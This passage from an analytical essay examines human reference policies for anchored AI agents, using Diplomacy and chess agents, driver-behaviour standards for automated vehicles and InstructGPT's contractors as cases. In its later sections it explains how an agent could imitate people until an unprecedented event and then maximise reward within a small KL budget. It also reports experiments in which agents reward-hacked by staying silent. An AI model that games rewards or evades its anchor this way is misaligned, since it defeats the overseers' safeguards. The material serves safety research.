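Voting does protect against rare harms. Let $p_{\max}$ be the pool's probability for its most common action. In the formula for $p_T(a)$, the denominator is at least $p_{\max}^{1/T}$. For T between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most $p(a)\,p_{\max}^{1/T-1}$. Hence

$$p_T(a)\le\frac{p(a)}{p_{\max}}.$$

This is the quantilizer's cap with $p_{\max}$ in place of q. If hidden costs are never negative, voting multiplies the pool's expected hidden cost by at most $1/p_{\max}$ at each step. When an invoice has unfamiliar bank details, the clerks phone the supplier about 70% of the time, so the factor is about 1.4. Voting would actually lower the cost here, because the clerks rarely pay an unverified account and voting makes this rarer. But if the most common action had a probability of only 5%, the cost could rise twentyfold.

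Designers can also use the vote as the reference policy for a reward-seeking agent. In the invoice example, the KL agent with β = 0.5 paid the unverified account 58% of the time. If its reference policy were the clerks' behaviour at T = 0.5, it would do so 6% of the time. With an imperfect model that gave faked settlements a probability of one in 10,000, the original agent faked them 4% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would reduce this to about 0.005%. Lowering the temperature of the reference policy is therefore an easy defence against a careless individual and small errors in the model.

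However, voting removes uncommon precautions as well as uncommon carelessness. At a low enough temperature, the agent would never pass an invoice to a manager, just as the 0.1-quantilizer never did. If only 30% of the clerks' responses were phone calls and the rest were immediate payments, the vote would remove the phone calls instead.

Voting separately at every step can also create hybrids. Suppose an invoice needs three checks, and each of three clerks makes a different one and skips the other two. Two of the three clerks skip any given check, so a policy that follows the majority and has no memory skips all three, which no clerk does. A policy that remembers the episode would follow a single clerk and make one check.

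### An anchored agent that plays Diplomacy

Voting doesn't use a reward, but researchers have built Diplomacy agents that pursue a reward while staying close to a human reference policy. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players give their orders simultaneously and need one another's support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves. An agent that learns only by playing against itself may develop conventions that people don't share.

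Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on human games and used it as the reference policy, or anchor, in a planning method called piKL. On each turn, the program samples up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy. A second network estimates how well each combination would turn out. The program then adjusts the simulated players' choices over many rounds. Each player i tries to maximise the KL objective from the invoice example, with the expected game score as the reward and λ in place of β. This leads to approximately

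$$\pi_i(a)\propto p_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda},$$

where $p_i$ is the human anchor and $Q_i(a)$ is the average value of action a against the other players' choices. A very large λ gives pure imitation, and λ = 0 removes the charge for departing from the anchor.

Jacob and colleagues measured how well each version predicted people's moves in 226 games, and its score against six copies of the imitation policy over 700 games. At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy and scored about 1.4 times as much, or roughly 20% of the points compared with an equal share of 14.3%. At λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 5% higher than planning without the KL penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

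They found something similar in chess, where adding a small amount of search to the strongest Maia network raised its accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. Versions with search could also win more than 85% of their games against the original network. Search improved both reward and similarity to people partly because the imitation policies were weaker than the people they copied, so some of the search corrected flaws in the imitation. If an agent already plays better than its demonstrators, search may not make it more like them.

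The chess search also uses a different anchor, implicitly penalizing KL(p‖π), the reverse of the usual divergence. This becomes infinite when the agent completely drops an action that people take, but not when it adds a new one. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little for strong, human-like play. For safety, the usual direction is clearly better because it penalizes new actions, and the main worry is an agent that adds a harmful one.

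### A range of opponents and a lower λ for itself

A single λ treats every player as equally attached to habit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a range. Its method, DiL-piKL, draws a new λ for each player in each round of planning, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. The higher a player's λ, the more the player sticks to familiar moves instead of looking for the best one.

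This helps because an imitation policy makes some blunders that most people would avoid. Suppose it makes a certain blunder 10% of the time, and the blunder loses 5% of the total score. By the formula above, a player with λ = 0.1 makes the blunder about 6% of the time, and one with λ = 0.01 makes it less than 0.1% of the time. The other two almost never make it. The average across the four players is 1.6%, so an agent that predicted play from the imitation policy alone would expect this blunder about six times as often as it should.

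The agent itself plays with a low λ of 0.0001, because it aims to respond well to people and imitating them more closely than necessary would lower its score. The other players don't know which λ it uses, so the planning stage still treats the agent as possibly any of the four types. On the first turn, the agent uses λ = 0.01 instead, which gives more varied and human-like openings.

Bakhtin and colleagues combined DiL-piKL with self-play training to produce two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. The tournament also included BRBot, which learned to play as well as possible against the imitation policy with no anchor of its own, and DORA, which learned from self-play without human data.

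| Agent | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranks cover everyone who played at least five games and use a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition. Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap with BRBot was much wider in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%. Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and a version as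 the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Diplodocus is a strong argument for learning from people, but its anchor constrains it very little. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty for an action with a reference probability of one in a million is about 0.14% of the total score. Jacob and colleagues proved that piKL's divergence from the anchor eventually stays below the largest possible reward divided by λ. For a maximum reward of 1, the limit is 10 nats per turn at λ = 0.1 and 10,000 nats at λ = 0.0001, which is too high to have any real effect. The shortlist of 30 actions probably restricts Diplodocus more, but self-play has altered the network that produces the shortlist.

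In Diplomacy the score is the real goal, so there is no harm that it misses. The tournament is decent evidence that human data helps an agent play alongside people, but it doesn't test whether an anchor prevents harm.

### One pool, many reference policies

The Diplomacy agents all used one anchor for a whole population of players. Chess records include each player's rating, so a model can take the rating as an input and predict how players at that level would move. This gives a separate reference policy for each rating, but each policy still combines the play of everyone at that rating, careful or careless.

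*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the newest of these models, which predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for its predecessor Maia-2 and 55.9% for the previous best system. Monroe and colleagues think accuracy on weaker players levels off at around 50% because those players are inconsistent. They expect stronger players to be more consistent but harder to model, and larger networks improved predictions most for stronger players. This matters for anchoring because even a perfect model of weak players would have to permit a wide range of moves, while a model of strong players may permit moves those players would never make.

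Accuracy also measures only how often the model's first choice matches the person's. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises this measure for missing the natural variability of human decisions. That variability matters for an anchored agent, because the probability that the reference policy gives a rare action determines how freely the agent can take it.

Other models imitate a single player. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), compares a new player with prototype players who each have many recorded games. It then adjusts the match using as few as 20 of the new player's own games, where an earlier method needed 5,000. In principle, designers could use a similar method to anchor an agent to the one person they trust most. But 20 games contain only about 800 positions, too few to show what this person does once in 10,000 decisions. The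 model has to infer that rare behaviour from the prototypes and the wider population, so it could combine a trusted person's style with the crowd's rare mistakes.

Choosing a rating doesn't remove what the network has learned from players at other ratings. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2 in more than a million positions where it blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating.

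The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on the network's activity at the highest rating. This supports one possibility raised by the two clerks, that a model stores shared abilities along with some information about which people use them.

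Retraining a layer for one concept generally made play worse on the others, so no single change improved play on all of them. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way. But designers shouldn't assume that a model set to imitate weak or cautious people lacks other people's abilities, or that it would need much further training to recover them.

### Asking for a player who doesn't exist

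A rating input also lets designers ask for a stronger player than any in the data. Maia-3 represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers,

$$e_k=\frac{5000-k}{5000}\,e_{\text{weak}}+\frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}.$$

The strongest human chess players have ratings of about 3000, and the top group in the training data includes everyone above 2600. A rating of 4000 is a valid input, but the network can respond to it only by extrapolating the trend among real players.

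Even when the requested skill level is within the human range, a model may play below it. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a rating-conditioned model called Allie and tested several versions in 7,483 online games. One version was given a rating of 2500 and always played its most probable move. It performed at only 2260 against opponents rated around 2500. Another version matched its rating input to its opponent and searched ahead, searching more in positions where people would think for longer, and performed at 2528. The extra strength came from planning, which the rating input alone couldn't supply.

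If a request for a superhuman player did work, no one would have demonstrated the resulting policy, so designers would have no records from which to estimate its hidden harm. They would have to run the model and observe the harm, which is difficult if the harm is rare or serious.

The choice of rating also matters. Suppose clerks who process 20 invoices an hour phone about 90% of the suppliers whose bank details have changed. The share falls to 70% among clerks who process 30 an hour and 50% among those who process 40. A model that continued this trend would phone only 10% if asked to process 60 an hour. If the designers had instead rated clerks by how much fraud they prevented, asking for a better clerk would probably have produced more phone calls. Designers who want a reference policy that is both skilled and careful therefore need to measure care separately, and should stay within the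 range of performance they have observed in people.

Voting is a more trustworthy way to surpass the demonstrators because each action it selects is already the most common one in the pool. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues stress that their effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The vote is less reliable in unfamiliar situations. Most chess positions after about move 15 occur in only one game, and a network that plays better than its demonstrators will reach some positions that they rarely would. In those positions, the network can only predict which move the players would have chosen most often.

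## The average driver and the careful driver as standards for automated vehicles

Regulators need a standard for approving automated vehicles, so they have had to decide whose driving counts as safe. The United Nations and the United Kingdom have both chosen a careful driver over an average one.

Testers mostly use the resulting models of human drivers to evaluate finished systems, not as reference policies. They put the system and the model driver into the same simulated emergency and compare the outcomes. The system can pass regardless of how it learned to drive, even if it drives quite unlike a person.

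The choice of people matters for both tests and anchors, but choosing average drivers does more damage with an anchor. A test based on average drivers sets a low standard for total harm, but an agent anchored to them can also do anything they sometimes do, including running red lights, and will be free to do it more often than they do if the proxy reward favours it.

### The driver in UN Regulation No. 157

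UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorways. It came into force on 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

The regulation sets some requirements as numbers. For example, the original text, which the legal research service Lexploria reproduces, requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds to the vehicle ahead at 60 km/h. For conditions the text doesn't specify, the system must limit risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. Human behaviour thus sets the standard for situations the drafters couldn't list, much as the clerks' records did for the payments assistant.

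An annex turns this driver into two computer models, which testers can use to judge whether a person could have prevented a given crash. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how the models handle a cut-in, where a slower car from the next lane moves in just ahead. The first model ignores the other car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding, and reaches its full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.

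The model handles fast cut-ins poorly because its delay is fixed. If the other car moves sideways at v metres per second, it has moved 0.375 + 1.15v metres by the time the model can brake. At 0.5 m/s it has moved 0.95 metres, so a car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has only just crossed the line. At 1.5 m/s it has moved 2.1 metres and is already in the model's path.

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers. They removed each driver's evasive action and let the model respond instead. The first model reacted in 34 of the events. It braked later than the driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second, and crashed in three, in all of which the other car was moving sideways quickly.

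The second model predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the threat. It never crashed, and it braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 events. But it seems oversensitive, and in one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

The comparison favours the people slightly, because the sample includes only events in which the driver avoided a crash. That probably matters little, since only three of the 685 events it was drawn from were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was average or worse. So the first "competent and careful" driver is slower to react to a cut-in than fairly ordinary young drivers. Designers who write a model of careful behaviour by hand need to check it against real people in near-misses. The only earlier check that Olleja and colleagues could find used routine motorway driving.

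### The new global rules and the UK standard

A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026 (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules start in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan jointly developed the technical regulation (Xinhua, *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). The competent and careful driver remained the general standard, at least in the draft that the UK government quoted a week before the vote.

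Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to write principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published ten draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to UK Parliament's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the government plans to have the necessary secondary legislation by the second half of 2027.

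The consultation paper places the careful and competent driver above the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or able to drive well but not always willing to. It defines careful driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It sets no numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met one. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

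The tenth draft principle is the closest these rules come to an instruction for choosing demonstrators. Under it, any data developers use from human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances, and be sufficiently representative of British drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Representing drivers broadly conflicts to some extent with including only those who follow the rules, since people who follow every traffic rule are probably unusual. Developers can reduce this conflict by selecting stretches of good driving from many people, as Waymo did.

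### Waymo's driver who never looks away

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tests its system against a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict (NIEON). In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain that the system must do at least as well as NIEON across groups of similar scenarios. They also say that nobody drives at NIEON's level all the time, because everyone looks away sometimes, if only to adjust the controls.

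Engström and colleagues (2022) developed the model's response timing in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*. People respond sooner when danger develops faster, so the researchers measured a *ramp-up time* for each event instead of using an older rule of thumb that gave drivers a fixed 1.25 seconds to respond to brake lights. The ramp-up time starts at the first surprising sign of trouble, such as brake lights on a clear motorway. It ends when the car ahead is visibly getting closer, which they define by how fast its image expands in the driver's view.

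They started with 60 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2. They dropped 14 in which the driver had looked away, one with a drowsy driver, five in which the driver never responded and four for technical reasons. A straight line fitted to the remaining 36 gives, in seconds,

$$\text{response time} = 0.63 + 0.47 \times \text{ramp-up time}.$$

The linear model predicts a response time of 0.63 seconds if the danger is obvious at once and 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to become obvious. It also explained 62% of the variation in average response times across four driving-simulator experiments. That is decent for such a simple model, but four averages are a weak test, and in one experiment people took 3.16 seconds when the model predicted 2.36.

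This screening selects the moments when drivers were attentive, whereas removing a careless player from a pool excludes a person. A driver who was watching the road in one of the 36 events may have been texting an hour earlier. NIEON combines the attentive moments of many drivers into one driver who is always attentive. It is therefore a useful hybrid, like the imagined clerk who makes every check that any colleague makes.

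However, NIEON can't serve as a reference policy for a whole journey because it covers only the emergency response. In a test, it takes over from Waymo's system at whatever speed that system was driving. If the system approached a junction too fast, NIEON would start at the same speed, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested both drivers on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They simulated 72 crashes, each time replacing one of the original drivers with Waymo's system. When the system replaced the driver whose surprising action had started the conflict, it avoided every crash.

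The harder cases were those in which Waymo's system had to respond to someone else. There were 36 of these, excluding three in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The system avoided 20 through ordinary driving, such as keeping to the speed limit or slowing early. The other 16 needed emergency braking or steering, so the researchers ran NIEON on them as well.

| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
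|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of NIEON's six crashes, NIEON hadn't begun to act before the impact. The comparison favoured NIEON in one way, because the researchers simulated braking alone, swerving left and swerving right and counted the best result, whereas a person would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

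Waymo's lead over NIEON is only two crashes, and Waymo's own researchers measured it in Waymo's simulator. The 20 crashes that needed no emergency response are at least as important, and NIEON provides no benchmark for them. The borrowed approach speed affected one case. NIEON took over at the speed limit, while the real driver had been travelling just below it, and NIEON's crash carried a slightly higher injury risk than the original.

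Waymo has since developed a broader model called ReD, for Reference Driver. According to Waymo (2026), ReD updates its estimates of what other road users intend, and chooses between braking, swerving and doing both. It can also avoid an emergency by slowing down in anticipation. ReD is therefore much closer to a complete policy than NIEON is, and a designer could in principle anchor an agent to it. Waymo uses it to assess how well its system avoids crashes.

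### How much drivers differ

A small group of drivers accounts for a large share of the risk. Guo and Fang (2013), in *Individual Driver Risk Assessment Using Naturalistic Driving Data*, analysed the 100-Car study, an earlier American project that recorded everyday driving. They sorted the drivers into three groups by how often they had crashes and near-crashes. About 6% of drivers had 3.95 such events per 1,000 miles, 12% had 1.75, and the rest had 0.39.

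If everyone drove the same distance, the riskiest 6% of drivers would cause about 31% of the events and the riskiest 18% would cause about 58%. These figures probably overstate the lasting differences between drivers. The researchers grouped drivers by the same events they then counted, so some of the high-risk drivers may just have been unlucky that year.

Removing the riskiest 6% of drivers would lower the pool's rate by about a quarter. That is worth doing, but most of the danger would remain because ordinary drivers also have lapses. In 14 of the 60 events that Engström and colleagues reviewed, the driver had looked away.

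Removing one kind of lapse from driving data may help less than expected. Scanlon and colleagues cite a naturalistic driving study in which people who weren't using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. A developer who deleted every recording of phone use would still have plenty of distracted driving in the data.

### Four references for one cut-in

Suppose a car starts to cut in 25 metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower than the car behind. If the car behind brakes as in the first UN model, it needs about 9.5 metres of that gap to match speeds. Its driver therefore has about 1.55 seconds to start braking.

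In a hypothetical group of 100 drivers, each driver meets this cut-in equally often. Drivers who are watching the road brake after 1.2 seconds and avoid the crash, while those who are looking away brake after 2.2 seconds and crash. The 30 careful drivers look away in 1% of encounters, the 60 ordinary drivers in 4%, and the 10 careless drivers in 40%.

The late brakers were looking elsewhere, but a clone trained only on the cars' movements has no data on that, so it learns late braking as something drivers sometimes choose to do. If the proxy reward favours short journeys, late braking may score highest, in which case a quantilizer will select it.

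| Reference | Crash rate when copied | Worst case for a 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 drivers | 6.7% | 67% |
| The median driver | 4% | 40% |
| The 30 careful drivers | 1% | 10% |
| A driver who always watches the road | 0 | 0 |

"The average driver" can mean a driver with the average response time or one with the average crash rate. The average response time of the 100 drivers is about 1.27 seconds, and an agent that always took 1.27 seconds would never crash, but the drivers' average crash rate is 6.7%. Scanlon and colleagues make the same distinction and note that a driver who always responded in the average way would probably crash much less than people do. Most of the harm comes from variation in responses, so a standard based on the average response is far stricter than one based on the average crash rate.

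A designer can get the last row from all 100 drivers, without finding an exceptional one, by dropping the 6.7% of encounters in which the driver looked away. Keeping only the 30 careful drivers discards 70% of the data and still leaves some crashes. Screening for attention requires recordings that show where drivers were looking, as the SHRP2 recordings do, and it would still keep the records of someone who tailgates with both eyes on the road.

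Doing the same for the payments assistant would be harder, because the log doesn't show whether a clerk was tired or in a hurry.

### What people mean by reasonable

Legal standards of care often refer to a reasonable person, and it isn't obvious whether "reasonable" describes what people do or what they ought to do. In *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive*, Bear and Knobe (2017) studied the related word "normal". They asked different groups of people for the average, ideal or normal amount of various things, such as hours of television watched in a day. The normal amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) found a similar pattern for reasonable amounts.

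If the same holds for driving, a reasonable driver is better than average but worse than ideal. In the cut-in example, the halfway point between the pool's average and the always-attentive driver would be a crash rate of about 3.4%. This standard would also change with the population of drivers, which is a poor property for a safety limit. If the number of careless drivers doubled to 20, with the extra ones replacing ordinary drivers, the average would rise to 10.3% and the halfway point to about 5.2%, even though the manoeuvre would be no harder.

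Neither study was about automated vehicles, and people may expect more of a machine than of each other. In workshops for the UK government, participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard and were more accepting once they understood that it meant better than average. They also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

### How high to set the standard

The main argument for using the average driver as the standard is that more people would die while waiting for a better system. Scanlon and colleagues cite Kalra and Groves (2017), who found that society would gain more from immediately deploying a hypothetical system slightly better than human drivers than from waiting for a much better one.

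The argument depends on what happens after deployment. Suppose a group of cars would cause 100 deaths a year with human drivers, a system that is 10% safer is ready now, and one that is 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Deploying the first system now saves 100 lives by the time the second arrives. But if early deployment delays the better system, perhaps because a bad crash turns the public against the technology, 80 more people die for each year of delay. A delay of 15 months would cancel the whole benefit. Early deployment could instead provide data that makes the better system ready sooner.

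There is also a good argument that an average standard is now too easy to be useful. The UK consultation paper cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. Waymo could therefore meet an average standard with a much worse system than the one it already has, though the paper warns that other companies' results may differ.

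Some respondents to the UK government's call for evidence considered even the "careful and competent" standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities suggests a higher standard could significantly increase public support. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined or measured a higher standard, and one respondent worried that very cautious vehicles would provoke aggressive driving by people around them. The government expects a higher standard would delay deployment, so it proposed that automated vehicles should at least match careful and competent drivers.

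NIEON weakens the objection about measurement, at least for emergency responses, because it is a defined standard that no person meets consistently. Ideal behaviour would be much harder to define for the rest of a journey, where a driver has to balance caution against holding up traffic.

The case for early deployment is about how safe a system must be before release, and it gives no reason to copy average drivers. A developer could release a system that is only slightly safer than the average driver because its sensors are still poor, and still use attentive, law-abiding driving as its reference policy. Its crashes would then come mostly from what its sensors missed, and fewer would come from drivers' bad habits that its proxy reward happened to favour.

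## The authors and contractors behind a language model's reference policy

A language model learns from a vast number of authors, and its developers could name few of them, let alone check how careful they were. The developers of a driving system, by contrast, can pick out recordings in which the driver was watching the road.

A language model learns to imitate people in two stages of training. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, so everyone who wrote that text is a demonstrator. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a much smaller set of example answers. The fine-tuned model can serve as the reference policy for reinforcement learning. That policy reflects the people who wrote the examples and, to an unknown degree, those who wrote the pretraining text.

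### Forty contractors and their instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the people behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed written requests. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI screened them for agreement with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. It also assessed how well they answered sensitive requests and asked which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Two of these four criteria favoured contractors who agreed with the researchers, so the contractors' judgements partly reflected the researchers' own.

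The chosen contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time when comparing outputs. A second group, who weren't screened and produced no training data, agreed 77% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have made the contractors more likely to agree.

The contractors' answers were a small part of InstructGPT's training. The fine-tuning set had about 12,700 examples, and the written answers came to roughly 620,000 tokens, about the length of five novels. Fine-tuning the largest model on them took about 1/740 of the computing power used for pretraining. The contractors wrote 89% of the prompts in that set, whereas the prompts for reinforcement learning all came from customers. InstructGPT could often answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, although very few examples showed either. In such cases, most of the behaviour probably came from the people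 who wrote the pretraining text.

OpenAI's researchers say they were aligning the model to several groups besides the contractors. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases themselves. Customers supplied most of the other prompts, and the first customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers say they aren't claiming that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

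The instructions may have mattered as much as the choice of people. OpenAI selected contractors who were good at spotting harmful content, but told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while they produced the training data. It reversed that order for the final evaluations. The researchers say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow an instruction even if doing so could cause harm. The payments office would have a similar problem if it told its most careful clerk to pay whatever a manager forwards. A clone trained on the clerk's records would learn to make careless payments, even though the clerk is careful.

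The same contractors' rankings also determined the reward. Anchoring is useful when demonstrators know something the reward leaves out, as the clerks knew about changed bank details. If the contractors didn't notice a harm, InstructGPT's reward might not penalize it and its reference policy might include it, and then anchoring would do little to prevent it.

OpenAI's preferred version of InstructGPT stayed close to the people who wrote its pretraining text in a second way, because its training objective included a term for predicting that text. The term limited the model's loss of ability on standard tests, but the researchers warn that it may make some undesirable behaviour more likely if the text contains such behaviour.

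InstructGPT is a historical example. A developer can also have another model write the example answers, which would indirectly add that model's authors and contractors to the pool.

### What an imitator can't rule out

Even records from perfectly careful people don't show what those people would do in a situation that has never arisen. Cohen and colleagues show how an anchored agent could exploit this uncertainty.

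Suppose the payments assistant's records contain no invoice in a foreign currency. One hypothesis is that the clerks would handle such an invoice in their usual way. Another is that they behave as usual until the first foreign invoice arrives, then do whatever earns the highest proxy reward. The second hypothesis is absurd, but it predicts the existing records as well as the first. A Bayesian learner weights hypotheses by their initial plausibility and by how well they predicted the data, so it can favour the first hypothesis only because the second is more complex.

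In the theorem, each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the demonstrators' actions, and its complexity is its length. Every extra bit halves the program's initial weight. Adding an instruction to maximise the reward once some event E has happened lengthens any such program by some number of bits, Δ. The original and altered programs make identical predictions until E happens, so earlier data cannot change their relative weights.

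Since every program has an altered version, the altered versions together keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the learner's belief. When E happens, the learner therefore assigns at least that probability to reward-maximising behaviour. By the same reasoning as for one careless player in a pool, an agent that switches to this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most Δ ln 2 nats. If the addition took ten bits, the probability would be at least about one in 1,000 and the divergence at most 6.9 nats.

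Theorem 1 says that when an unprecedented event happens, there is a policy that comes as close as one likes to the highest achievable reward and still stays near the imitator. The published bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)<\frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)}{\ln 2}.$$

Here π is the reward-seeking policy, ξ is the Bayesian imitator, U is the reward function, h is the history so far and v is the reward level the policy must exceed. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search procedure and a few conditional statements. The proof supports a bound about half as large, because its last step multiplies the number of bits by ln 2 instead of dividing by it.

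The bound doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators are, or directly on how many records they leave. More records help only by including more events, which makes the next new event take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It grows this slowly because even a very late moment can have a short description, such as "step number two to the power of a thousand". An agent can imitate people until such a moment and save its budget for afterwards.

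The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 nats is dangerous, because 10 nats correspond to only about 14 bits of program, and a search procedure surely takes more. If the whole addition to the program took 300 bits, the bound would be about 208 nats. But an agent that acts for a long time may have a budget of that size without anyone noticing. Even a limit of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over a million tokens.

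This problem is harder to fix by changing the demonstrators than one person's carelessness is. The owners could replace the careless clerk with a hundred careful ones, but none of them would have handled a foreign invoice either. Only their behaviour after the event, or an imitator that treats its own uncertainty differently, can settle what they would do.

### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the pretrained version of Mixtral, an openly available language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral also served as the reference policy.

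The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as in InstructGPT. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a stronger penalty stopped it from learning at all. They therefore designed a policy network that couldn't exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

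The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student often falls silent as well, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. Empty turns are also short, so more of them fit into a 256-token conversation. The agents with 20 nats could establish complete silence, and even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The agents with 10 nats were only moderately successful at this.

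Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the reference policy itself predicted more silence, so further empty replies added less divergence, just as a careless player's later shortcuts add less once the player has already taken a few. When the conversation was twice as long and the budget unchanged, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often.

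GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the transcript from the agent named first.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral itself | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral itself | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

An agent can stay within 10 nats of human behaviour and still always do something that people do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose text the model learned from.

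That is plausible, but nobody counted the empty turns. Web text may well contain blank scripts and worksheets that give speakers' names but no words, so its authors could have supplied more empty turns than teachers would. The experiment also leaves out an important part of the theory. The theorem's policy is simple because it maximises the reward, which isn't why silence is simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their agents were too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment is better evidence for a more modest claim, that an agent can use a small budget early to move a language model into a strange pattern and then stay there using little more of the budget.

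### An imitator that asks for help

The imitator in the theorem is dangerous because it averages over everything the demonstrators might do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that instead considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

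Suppose three models of a clerk fit the records equally well but disagree about an invoice with changed bank details.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the supplier | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Pass to a manager | 25% | 40% | 20% | 28% | 20% |
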